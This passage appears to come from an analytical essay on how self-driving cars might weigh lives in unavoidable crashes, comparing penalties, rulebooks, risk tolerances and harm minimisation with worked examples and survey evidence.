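The two constraints are handled the same way mathematically, although one is a duty and the other is a fact about machinery. Pickering and Burnham add that this work does not cover ethical decisions in a collision. It is therefore weak evidence that constraints work well once a crash is unavoidable.

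### One crash under five rules

In the falling-rock case, the car has five passengers and there is one lawful pedestrian in the other lane. The moral rule forbids the car from killing a pedestrian. If the Swedish constant is used as a finite penalty for breaking the rule, swerving is as bad as 3.33 + 1.05 = 4.38 passengers' deaths and continuing is as bad as 5, so the car swerves.

The most direct way to make the rule absolute is to remove options. The software lists the available paths, deletes every path that kills a pedestrian, and picks the best of the rest:

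choose the highest V(a) among the options a with violation(a) = 0

The only remaining option is to continue, which kills all five passengers. The result would be the same with fifty passengers in a bus, because the utility of the swerve is not part of the comparison.

A designer can instead rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company. Each rule gives every outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance, and a rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. In the rock case, the top rule could count dead pedestrians and the second rule dead passengers. Continuing would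 then score (0, 5) and swerving (1, 0). The car compares the first numbers and stays in its lane. It would compare the second numbers only if the first were equal.

Instead of ranking one rule above another, a rulebook can leave the two incomparable, which lets the manufacturer choose, or give them equal rank, which lets the designer merge them into a weighted sum. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both point out that a weighted formula corresponds to a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank. In these terms, people who treat moral rules as costs and people who treat them as constraints disagree about which rules share a rank.

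The remaining method is to keep the utility function and raise the penalty. If the penalty equals 1,000 passengers' deaths, swerving scores −1,001.05 and continuing scores −5, so the car continues. No ordinary road vehicle carries enough people to reverse that choice, so when outcomes are certain, the penalty has the same effect as a ban. An infinite penalty would prevent the swerve for any number of passengers, but it would also give every option that might kill a pedestrian a score of minus infinity, so the car couldn't rank those options.

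All the absolute methods give the same answer for the falling rock, but their answers differ in two variations. In the first, there is no rock and the passengers will survive either way, but three pedestrians are in the car's lane and one is in the other lane. In the second, the rock is falling and the other lane looks empty, but there is a 0.1% chance that it contains a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed and the car would kill. The table assumes that each penalty applies once per crash, in proportion to the probability of killing a pedestrian in either lane.

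| Treatment of the rule | Rock ahead, one pedestrian in the other lane | Three pedestrians ahead, one in the other lane | Rock ahead, 0.1% chance of a pedestrian in the other lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3.33 passengers | Swerves | Swerves | Swerves |
| Forbidden options removed | Stays | No option left | Stays |
| Rules in strict order | Stays | Swerves | Stays |
| Penalty of 1,000 passengers | Stays | Swerves | Swerves |
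| Infinite penalty | Stays | Tie | Stays |

### When every option breaks the rule

Gerdes and Thornton note that each added constraint makes it more likely that the car will meet a situation in which it can't satisfy them all. The software must still choose an action in that situation, because the car is moving.

One reply is to reword the rule so that it forbids only turning towards anyone who would otherwise survive. Staying on course is then always permitted, so the car always has an option. But if there are three pedestrians in its lane and one in the other, the car now kills three people to avoid turning towards one. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar proposal, that a machine should not act on its own where there is no consensus about the right action. It answers that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, and gives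 the difference between active and passive euthanasia as an example. A defender of the reworded rule can accept this and still think that turning is worse, but must then explain why three people should die because of the lane the car happened to be in.

Engineers have a standard remedy called a slack variable. The constraint holds as long as some path satisfies it, and when none does, the software replaces it with a very high cost and looks for the smallest violation. Gerdes and Thornton would set these costs to produce an order of priority:

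1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding the collision would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding the collision would break one of the first two.

These rules need only a rough classification of what is in the road and no prediction of injuries, which helps because the sensors reveal so little. Gerdes and Thornton concede that the outcome will sometimes be worse overall, for example when a pedestrian's minor injury would be less bad for society than the property damage that prevents it. They suggest that society might accept this in return for cars that clearly respect human life. Other consequences are harder to accept. A car that followed these rules would hit another car head-on to avoid brushing against a cyclist. In the rock case, it would hit the rock, which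 is only an object, however many passengers died, because the rules don't mention passengers.

A critic could say that slack variables undermine the case for constraints, since they turn the constraint into a penalty in just the kind of dilemma for which people wanted it. A defender can reasonably reply that breaking a rule the car can't keep is different from breaking one for a benefit. When pedestrians are in both lanes, the car will kill at least one of them whatever it does, so choosing one death over three doesn't mean it would break the rule for a benefit. When the rock falls, the car can keep the rule by staying in its lane, so the constraint still holds.

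Rulebooks avoid the problem. Censi and colleagues use "no concept of infeasibility" in them, because a car whose options are all terrible must still take the least terrible one. This works only if the violation scores measure how badly the car breaks a rule. If the top rule records only whether any pedestrian dies, both options score 1 when there are pedestrians in both lanes, and the next rule decides. If that rule is to keep to the lane, the car stays in its lane and kills three people, even if swerving would kill fewer. For unavoidable collisions, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

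They also tested a crash in which fault matters. A car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when, in its software's model of the road, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. It could not brake in time. With a single rule against collisions, which scored them by speed at impact, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had slightly more room to slow down. With a separate, higher-ranked rule against collisions for which the car would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving on the wrong side.

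That is reasonable when the two impacts are nearly equal, but a strict order would give the same result however much they differed. The car would avoid causing a gentle bump even if the alternative was a high-speed crash that was someone else's fault. A designer could prevent this by giving the two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum, but the car would then trade off fault against the severity of the impact.

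### Very small risks

Driving past a pedestrian always carries some risk of killing them. A car that gave absolute priority to avoiding that risk could hardly drive, and Wongpiromsarn, who helped to develop rulebooks, gives an example that shows why. A car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, and 25 metres ahead a group of people is walking along the pavement. One of them might trip or step out without looking. Others want to cross and may take a slowing car as a signal to do so. The car has four options, and the probabilities used in the example are invented.

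| Option | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed at impact | Lower-ranked rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, stay in lane | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Brake gently | 1% | 13 m/s | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake hard and stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move out of lane by 1 m | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, and lane keeping comes next, above traffic flow and comfort. If the top rule tolerates no risk, the car has to eliminate the 0.1% chance of hitting someone. Because lane keeping outranks comfort, it must brake hard rather than leave its lane. It would therefore make an emergency stop for every such group of people on a pavement.

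Wongpiromsarn's remedy is to give each rule a tolerance γ and to count only the risk above it:

violation = max(risk − γ, 0)

All options within the tolerance are then equally good under that rule, and the car uses the lower-ranked rules to choose between them. It drives on at its normal speed if it may accept a collision probability of up to 0.1%, but brakes hard if the limit is 0.09%. The choice also depends on how the designer measures risk. If the designer counts only the worst possible impact and sets the tolerance between the two impact speeds in the table, the car brakes gently, because 13 metres per second is acceptable and 15 is not. This makes a collision ten times as likely. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no option is best under every measure and tolerance.

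A very large finite penalty needs no such limit. With a penalty of 1,000 passengers, a car with five people in it would swerve away from the rock if the chance of killing a hidden pedestrian were below about 0.5%, and a car with one person would do so below 0.1%. This is why the 1,000-passenger penalty and the infinite one give different results in the last column of the table of five rules. However, even a large finite penalty still trades the bystander's safety against the passengers', so five passengers can impose more risk on a bystander than one can, whereas the person who wanted an absolute rule wanted the number of passengers to make no difference.

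### One act or many

Under a limit on probability, whether acts are permitted can also depend on whether the car considers them singly or together, a problem that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised in 2006. Suppose the car may do nothing that has more than a 1% chance of killing a bystander. A rock falls, and the car can save its passengers by a swerve that has a 0.6% chance of killing someone hidden behind a parked van. A few seconds later a second rock falls, and another swerve has a 0.6% chance of killing a different person. The limit permits each swerve on its own, but it forbids the two together because the chance that they kill at least one person is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2%.

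Whether the limit allows the swerves could then depend on how far ahead the software plans. A planner that looks three seconds ahead considers the swerves one at a time and makes both. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead and can foresee both rocks finds a single path with a risk of 1.2% and rejects it. Small risks add up in the same way in ordinary driving. With Wongpiromsarn's invented figure of 0.1% per group, a car that drove past 100 groups of pedestrians would have a 9.5% chance of hitting someone, and after 693 groups the chance would be about 50%, although each pass was within the limit.

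If the designer applied the limit to everything the car does in a year, a swerve that was permitted in January would be forbidden once the car had used up its allowance. A limit for a whole fleet would ground every car in it.

Applying the limit to each person at risk is more promising. The two swerves endanger different people, neither of whom faces more than a 0.6% risk of death, so the car may make both. This also fits the idea behind many constraints, which is to protect individuals rather than limit total harm. But it would let the car swerve past 200 people at 0.6% each, which would kill 1.2 of them on average. A limit that each car applies separately also gives little protection to a pedestrian who meets hundreds of cars a day.

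Penalties proportional to the expected number of people killed avoid this problem, because two risks of 0.6% carry the same total penalty as one of 1.2%. A rulebook can copy this by ranking options by expected deaths with no tolerance, but then the smallest difference in risk to pedestrians overrides every other consideration, and the car goes back to making emergency stops. Any tolerance above zero brings back the Jackson and Smith problem. An engineer may accept this, since a speed limit is also a crude tool that ignores how risks add up. The problem is more serious for someone who holds that the rule against killing is absolute, because they have to say how much risk of breaking it is allowed, and their theory doesn't specify an amount, just as threshold deontology doesn't specify K.

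### Official rules and forbidden information

Governments can also tell designers what a car may consider. *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019) summarises the position of an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry, which reported in 2017. The commission ruled out considering individual features such as age or gender in dilemmas. It reached no clear conclusion about the number of people harmed, and it made no concrete proposals for designing or regulating the decision software, saying that more research was needed. Its recommendations were not legally binding.

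A ban on using information about age has a simple mathematical form: V must be the same in any two situations that differ only in people's ages. This constraint avoids all the difficulties above, because it needs no limit on probability and never leaves the car without an option, since a formula can always leave out a variable. It is the easiest to build in of all the constraints proposed for crashes.

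A ban on using age must cover the constant as well as the weights, since most of the Swedish age effect is in the constant. A designer who obeyed the ban would use one set of coefficients for everyone. With the coefficients for adults, a car with five passengers swerves into a lone ten-year-old, whereas with the coefficients for children it stays in its lane. Few people would want the car to swerve into the child. Sütfeld and colleagues' participants, most of them students, spared children in about 90% of the cases where a child was at risk.

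The commission's ban, as Sütfeld and colleagues report it, does not obviously cover blame. Crossing on red is an action, not a personal feature like age or gender, so the ban might allow a lower penalty for hitting jaywalkers.

Age can also return through predictions of injury. Pickering and Burnham list three factors that influence whether a pedestrian survives: her age, the type of vehicle and the speed of the impact. They keep age fixed in their model, partly to simplify the ethics. Even with no age weight in its utility function, a car that used age to predict deaths more accurately would probably favour old people, because they are more easily killed. Gerdes and Thornton describe a similar example by the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without because the one with the helmet is more likely to survive. Cars that did this would discourage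 people from wearing helmets. A regulator therefore has to say whether the ban covers only how the car values lives or also how it predicts who will die.

Kim and colleagues would not be satisfied with a ban of this kind. They object to using ethical rules to filter what a machine learns from people's behaviour, because the machine would still treat the remaining facts about people as moral instructions. A designer who deletes the survey result on age but keeps the Swedish constant is still taking a moral instruction from a survey.

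Censi and colleagues want national and global regulations, made after an informed public debate, to settle the rules and priorities on safety and liability. They say that "it should not be up to engineers to choose these important aspects". In 2019, they estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. nuTonomy's production software had about 15 at the time. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses 25 rules to evaluate driving, but some are still stand-ins. The rule on lane selection is a placeholder that no car can violate, and two others measure how closely the car follows a recorded drive.

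Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator write the rulebook and the designer add a measure of risk and a tolerance for each rule. But in the example of the pedestrians on the pavement, the order of the rules stayed the same, and whether the car drove past or made an emergency stop depended only on the tolerance. A regulator who fixed the order but left the tolerances to carmakers would therefore leave them much of the moral decision.

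## The case for minimising deaths without a constant

Anyone who treats the rule against swerving into people as a cost has to choose K, and anyone who treats it as a constraint has to choose how much risk it tolerates. A designer can avoid both choices by leaving the rule out, so that the car simply takes the option with the fewest expected deaths. In the notation used for the Swedish survey, this harm-minimising rule sets K to 0 and w to 1:

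V(continue) = −passengers

V(swerve) = −pedestrians

Defenders of harm minimisation argue that a death is as bad for the person who dies whether the car turned or stayed in its lane, so the car should cause as few deaths as it can. Opponents can agree that every death is equally bad and still think that turning towards someone is wrong in itself. Most people seem to share that feeling, so defenders have to explain why it is a mistake.

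### Reluctance to act as an overextended rule

The psychologist Jonathan Baron's explanation is that people learn rules that work in most cases and go on applying them where the reason for them is missing. Baron (1994) points out in *Nonconsequentialist decisions* that harmful acts are usually more intentional than harmful omissions, and therefore more blameworthy. People go on condemning the act more even when the intention is the same. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) explained omission bias the same way after experiments that held intentions and consequences constant. Baron thinks that moral philosophers acquire the habit too, so he does not accept intuitions about acts and omissions as evidence that the distinction matters.

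Baron's explanation applies to a self-driving car, because the programmer writes the instructions to stay and to swerve long before the crash and with the same aim. A difference in intention therefore can't justify a constant. But the explanation doesn't refute other reasons a defender of the constant may have, such as the pedestrian's claim not to be endangered for other people's benefit.

Baron also gives a positive argument, based on the rules we have reason to want other people to follow. Suppose a girl has a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease, but its side effects kill 5 in 10,000. She wants to live, so she should want whoever decides for her to vaccinate her. Someone who withholds the vaccine for fear of killing her leaves her with twice the risk of death. Baron allows an exception for people who care how they die, apart from their moral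 views. Some patients, for example, might want doctors to withhold treatment but not to kill them. He doubts that people generally have such desires.

Baron asks us to put aside the moral norms we already hold, because relying on them would beg the question, and then to choose norms by how well they serve our goals. A deontologist will object, because this removes the deontologist's reasons before the comparison begins.

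The vaccine also differs from the falling rock, because the girl faces both risks herself. When the car swerves, the passengers gain and the pedestrian loses, so the pedestrian has a strong reason to want cars to have a constant. Baron's argument extends to the car only if both sides would want the same rule from some point of view.

### What the constant costs

Suppose the falling-rock crash happens 25 times, once for each combination of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. These crashes involve 75 passengers and 75 pedestrians. The table shows how many of these people die under the harm-minimising rule and under the average respondent's rule in each version of the survey. The figures are calculated from the coefficients that Habla and colleagues published. The harm-minimising car stays in its lane when the two groups are the same size.

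| Rule | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| CONTROL | 70 | 1 | 71 |
| BLAME | 44 | 14 | 58 |
| AGE | 75 | 0 | 75 |

The CONTROL rule saves 19 pedestrians but kills 35 more passengers, a net increase of 16 deaths. Nearly all of this increase comes from the constant, not the weights on lives. If the designer deletes the constants and keeps the weights, the three Swedish rules cause 55, 55 and 57 deaths.

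The totals count everyone equally, which some respondents would dispute. Compared with the harm-minimising rule, the AGE rule saves 20 children but kills 40 more adults. Someone who thinks a child's death is more than twice as bad as an adult's would prefer the AGE rule.

Real crashes are not distributed like this. A car with one passenger never holds more people than there are pedestrians, so the constant adds no deaths. With two passengers it adds one death, and only when there is a single pedestrian in the other lane. The cases with four or five passengers account for 12 of the 16 extra deaths. If most cars carry one or two people, the constant therefore adds well below 16 deaths per 25 real crashes of this kind.

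### Choosing a rule before knowing your role

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. In the car's case, you would choose its rule without knowing whether you will be a passenger or a pedestrian. If you are equally likely to be any of the 150 people in the 25 crashes, your risk of death is 37% under the harm-minimising rule, 39% under BLAME, 47% under CONTROL and 50% under AGE. For any mix of crashes, this risk is the number of deaths divided by the number of people involved, so the rule with the fewest deaths always gives you the best chance of surviving.

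Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect whoever ends up worst off, which need not minimise total risk. In these crashes, the harm-minimising rule achieves both aims. Passengers are worse off than pedestrians under all four rules, and their risk is lowest under this one, at 47%, compared with 93% under CONTROL.

People who reason from behind a veil of ignorance become more willing to save the larger number. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, ran seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants. Those who had first reasoned this way made more utilitarian choices afterwards, including in a policy decision about self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues rule out anchoring, probabilistic reasoning and taking another person's perspective as explanations. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian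 Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, take the results as support for consequentialism.

That goes further than the experiments, which show that people become more utilitarian when they think about a dilemma as a gamble over their own survival. A deontologist disputes that they should think about it that way. The veil also doesn't always favour the highest total. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, reports research in which people behind the veil gave priority to helping the least advantaged.

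### From deaths to risk

Harm minimisation works well under uncertainty. The car adds up everyone's chance of dying on each path and takes the path with the lowest sum. Turning carries no penalty in itself, so the car needs no definition of staying on course, and it doesn't matter whether two swerves count as one act or two. If everyone's risk falls from 100% to 10%, the car makes the same choice.

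*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* shows how a planner can work with risks. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich wrote a trajectory planner that calculates a risk for every road user on each possible path:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision, which depends on a neural network's forecast of where everyone else is going. H is the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated it from American crash records, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It rises with the change in speed that road user A undergoes when hit by B:

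Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 × v(A) × v(B) × cos α)

The m's are masses, the v's are speeds, and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, her speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. She therefore has a much higher H than the passengers, although the formula doesn't favour pedestrians as such. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

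The planner then combines the risks into one cost for each path:

J(risk) = w(B) × J(B) + w(E) × J(E) + w(M) × J(M) − w(B) × J(R)

- J(B), the Bayes term, is the average risk over all road users.
- J(E), the equality term, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- J(M), the maximin term, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
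- J(R), the responsibility term, is the sum of r × R over all road users, where r is a person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1.

None of these terms penalises turning, but only J(B) minimises harm. The equality term, J(E), can make the car choose a path that is more dangerous overall. Suppose one path puts a passenger at a 4% risk and a pedestrian at none, while another puts each at 3%. With equal weights on J(B) and J(E), and the other terms left out, the first path scores 2 + 4 = 6 and the second 3 + 0 = 3. The car takes the second path because its score is lower, even though its combined risk is 6% instead of 4%. A designer who only wanted to minimise harm would set w(E) and w(M) to zero and drop J(R).

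Responsibility can come from breaking traffic rules, from having more room to avoid a collision (as the driver behind does in a rear-end crash), or simply from driving a heavy vehicle. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area that each road user can legally reach, and assigns them responsibility for a collision outside it. The planner can't distinguish someone who runs into the road carelessly from someone escaping an attacker.

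The printed formulas contain two errors. The preprint gives the last term of the cost as J(B) instead of J(R). More seriously, J(B) is an average but J(R) is a sum. With ten road users, each person's risk counts for one tenth in J(B), so anyone with an r above 0.1 would have a negative weight, and endangering them would lower the car's cost. The researchers say that the planner never tries to endanger anyone, so they presumably meant J(R) to be an average too.

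The planner also rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path is available. In that case it ignores comfort and progress and considers only J(risk). The researchers don't specify the maximum or the weights, which they want society to decide.

They tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, weighting the principles equally, and compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to its own car was similar. The few simulated accidents mostly showed the same pattern, but total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about the same as under the selfish planner.

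These results are evidence against selfish cars. They provide little evidence about the constant, because no planner in the comparison had a penalty for swerving, and none minimised total risk alone. The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and could not react, so the researchers left out responsibility. According to the university's own announcement (TUM, 2023), the software had run only in simulations, and road tests with a research vehicle would follow.

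### Whether the pedestrian is a means

A common objection to saving the larger number is that it uses people as means. The surgeon who kills a healthy man for his organs does use him, because the five patients would die without him. But in the falling rock case, the car doesn't use the pedestrian, because the passengers would be just as safe if the other lane were empty.

In some other crashes, however, a harm-minimising car would use people to save others. For example, a car whose brakes have failed on a hill above a crowded market would aim for a cyclist if hitting him would slow it enough. A planner could detect this by recalculating the path's outcome without the cyclist. If everyone else would then be worse off, the path depends on hitting him. A designer could forbid such paths with few extra deaths, since they must be very rare, but would then have accepted one moral constraint.

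The pedestrian at the rock has a better complaint, because she has to bear a danger that belonged to the people in the car. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) cites a rule from Germany's ethics commission that supports her: driverless cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save occupants. Defenders of harm minimisation can reply that most people are pedestrians on some days and passengers on others, so minimising harm lowers their overall risk. But this doesn't help someone who never rides in such a car. In the 25 crashes, replacing the CONTROL rule with the harm-minimising one raises a pedestrian's risk from about 1% to 27%. She could accept that increase from behind the veil, but in real life she knows she has no car and won't get the passenger's share of the benefit.

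### When the predictions are wrong

A car that minimises deaths has to predict them, and its predictions will often be poor. Suppose a car with two passengers detects what seems to be a rock in its lane, and there is a pedestrian in the other lane. If the rock is really a shadow, swerving kills the pedestrian without saving anyone.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a constant, because the car can account for it when calculating expected deaths. If f is the probability that there is no rock, continuing kills 2 × (1 − f) people on average and swerving kills one. The car should therefore swerve only if f is below 50%. With the CONTROL constant, it would never swerve to save two passengers, even if the rock were certain to be there.

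Overconfidence is a more serious problem. A car that estimates f at 10% when the true figure is 60% will swerve, although staying would kill only 0.8 people on average. The obvious remedy is to correct the probabilities using records of how often the sensors were wrong. A penalty of 3.33 lives is a crude substitute because it is the same for a doubtful shadow as for a clearly seen rock. The Munich planner's collision probabilities do not yet account for errors in detecting other road users, only for uncertainty about where they will move.

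A consequentialist can also have a reason to favour staying in lane. People on the road and the pavement rely on cars to follow their lanes, and a car that sometimes leaves its lane, even for good reasons, is harder to predict. If that causes accidents, the designer should count them. The penalty for leaving the lane would still be an estimate of expected deaths, which engineers would revise as crash data came in, and it need not be close to the Swedish figure.

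### Whether people would buy the car

Passengers may refuse to buy a car that would kill them to save others. The best-known evidence is *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of American residents. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

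People were less willing to buy a car that minimised casualties than one that always protected its passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine riding with a family member and rate how likely they were to buy each type, on a scale up to 100. The medians were 19 and 50 respectively. People were also less willing to buy if the law made cars minimise casualties. Among 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents, by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They add that these attitudes date from the beginning of a public debate and may not last.

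In these surveys, passengers die because the car minimises casualties, while in the Swedish survey they die mostly because it does not swerve. Under the CONTROL rule, 70 of the 75 passengers in the 25 crashes die, twice as many as under the harm-minimising rule. Buyers who object to being sacrificed therefore have even more reason to avoid a car with the Swedish constant.

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss an argument by Gogoll and Müller for making harm minimisation compulsory. Four owners each program a car to hit either a wall, which endangers the owner, or five pedestrians. In one illustrative version, each owner gets 16 points if all choose the wall and 8 if all choose the pedestrians. An owner who alone chooses the wall gets only 4, while the others get 12. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so self-interested owners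 will all choose the pedestrians and end up worse off than if they had all chosen the wall.

Across four experiments, most real participants instead programmed their cars to hit the wall, and they were more likely to do so when others did. In an experiment with 111 people, many would accept a higher risk to themselves than the one they spared the pedestrians, but the greater their own risk, the greater the risk to the pedestrians had to be. A strict harm minimiser would choose the wall whenever each of the five pedestrians faced more than a fifth of the driver's risk. The choices were hypothetical, and participants did not have to buy anything.

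Takaguchi and colleagues considered letting buyers choose the rule. They surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan, after telling them that driverless cars would cut accidents by 90–94%. Participants picked a setting for their own car and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to buy one if every car had the same setting. They also chose between pairs of cars with different settings and prices. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each setting was worth to participants. The last column shows the price rise that participants would dislike as much as switching away from the setting that saves the most lives.

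| Setting (Britain / Japan) | Preferred for own car | Likelihood of buying if compulsory | Equivalent price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 46% / 25% | 4.14 / 4.17 | – |
| Save the pedestrians | 23% / 57% | 3.58 / 4.77 | £10,700 / −£4,180 |
| Save the occupants | 23% / 16% | 4.13 / 4.12 | £3,170 / £6,470 |

The average likelihood of buying was 5.13 in Britain and 5.66 in Japan before settings were mentioned, so every compulsory setting made some people less likely to buy. Harm minimisation was the most popular choice in Britain, but not in Japan. Preferences also changed easily. When participants imagined a young relative often riding in the car, 57% in Britain and 40% in Japan wanted it to save the occupants.

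The share of British participants who said they were likely to buy a self-driving car fell from 74% when the question mentioned no setting to 47% under the most popular compulsory setting, which protected the occupants. A rough calculation shows that this drop could matter more than the rule itself. Suppose human drivers would cause 1,000 deaths, self-driving cars prevent 90% of the deaths in the traffic they replace, and people buy as they say they will. At 74% uptake there are 334 deaths, of which self-driving cars cause 74. At 47% there are 577. The lower uptake therefore adds 243 deaths, while even a perfect crash rule would prevent only the 74 caused by self-driving cars.

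Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that a choice of settings may save the most lives, at least at first. Their evidence is indirect, because they never asked how likely people were to buy a car with a choice of settings. For comparison, they used the answers to the earlier question, which mentioned no settings. They also suggest that governments could offer a choice while human drivers remain on the road and later require every car to save the most lives.

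A recent choice experiment casts doubt on whether buyers care much about the rule. In *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between self-driving cars that differed in whom they protected, who was liable for accidents, how often accidents happened, whether the owner could personalise the algorithm, and price. Whether the car protected the driver or the pedestrian had no significant effect on their choices. People were more willing to accept a car if it had a lower accident rate or if manufacturers or software developers were liable instead of drivers.

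This is probably closer to a real purchase than a survey that asks only about sacrifice. Still, buyers with opposite preferences could produce an average effect near zero, and men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver. The experiment also didn't include a car that saves the larger number of people, so it can't show how many people would buy one.

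## What the constant and the weights measure

To decide whether to use the Swedish constant, replace it with a ban or leave it out, a carmaker needs to know what its value of 3.33 passengers measures. The survey alone isn't enough to determine this, because its pedestrians died only if the car swerved. Any reason respondents had for favouring pedestrians therefore raised the constant, whether or not they minded the car swerving.

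### One constant, several causes

Habla and colleagues list four possible causes. Respondents may protect pedestrians because they expect to be pedestrians themselves. They may blame the passengers, since nobody would have had to die if the car had stayed off the road. They may dislike an algorithm that actively chooses to kill. Or they may see the current path as normal and any departure from it as a loss, which economists call status quo bias. The article's results section calls the constant an "aversion to swerve", but its conclusion describes an aversion to sacrificing pedestrians, which is a different attitude, and the constant alone can't establish both. The conclusion leaves the cause to future research.

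Self-interest is the least likely of the four explanations. Among the respondents, 51% drove to work and only 13% walked, and how they commuted hardly affected their answers.

The remaining explanations would produce cars that behave identically when the rock falls but very differently in other situations. Suppose the brakes fail with a pedestrian in the car's lane, and swerving would send the car into a barrier and kill its passengers. If the constant measures only reluctance to act, here it protects the passengers, and a car with one passenger would run over four pedestrians and swerve only for five. If the constant measures only concern for pedestrians, the car would swerve and kill as many as four passengers to save one pedestrian. Both results come from the published coefficients.

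### Two terms and a crossed design

Separating the two attitudes takes two fixed terms. Let A be a penalty for swerving, and let F be a fixed penalty for hitting people on foot, both measured in passengers' deaths. With the rock ahead and the pedestrians in the other lane,

V(continue) = −passengers

V(swerve) = −A − F − w × pedestrians

With the pedestrians ahead and the barrier to the side,

V(continue) = −F − w × pedestrians

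V(swerve) = −A − passengers

In the first version the fixed penalty on hitting pedestrians is A + F, and in the second it is F − A. A researcher who runs both versions gets two constants, K1 and K2, and can solve for the two terms:

A = (K1 − K2) / 2

F = (K1 + K2) / 2

The Swedish survey gives only K1, which is 3.33. If K2, the constant from the mirror version, were also 3.33, A would be zero. If K2 were −3.33, F would be zero, and if it were 1, A would be about 1.2 and F about 2.2. The design has to vary the car's default path independently of the numbers of people and assign respondents to the two versions at random, so that a difference between K1 and K2 can't come from a difference between the groups.

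Putting pedestrians in both lanes is a useful third version. F then applies to both options and cancels, which leaves A alone.

Even the full design leaves F ambiguous, because blaming the people in the car has the same effect as caring more about the people outside it. To separate the two explanations, a survey would also have to vary how responsible the passengers are for being in the car, for example by comparing the car's owner on a pleasure trip with an unconscious patient on the way to hospital.

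### Changing the default path

In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) ran both versions with one passenger and one pedestrian. In their first study, the car headed for the pedestrian and could swerve into a barrier. In their second, it headed for the barrier and could swerve into the pedestrian. American participants recruited online saw drawings adapted from the Moral Machine, and 1,212 of them remained in the analysis of the two studies.

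If people were reluctant to have the car act, fewer of them should have sacrificed the pedestrian in the second study, where doing so meant swerving. Roughly a quarter sacrificed the pedestrian in each study. The odds of doing so were 0.87 times as high in the second study as in the first (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.16), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the two-term model, reversing the path changes the lead for hitting the pedestrian by 2A. The natural logarithm of 0.87 is −0.14, so A is about 0.07 on the logit scale. The strong overall preference for the pedestrian implies an F of about 1. If the Swedish respondents had the same mixture of motives, reluctance to act would account for about 0.2 of their 3.33 passengers, or about 0.6 at the upper end of the confidence interval.

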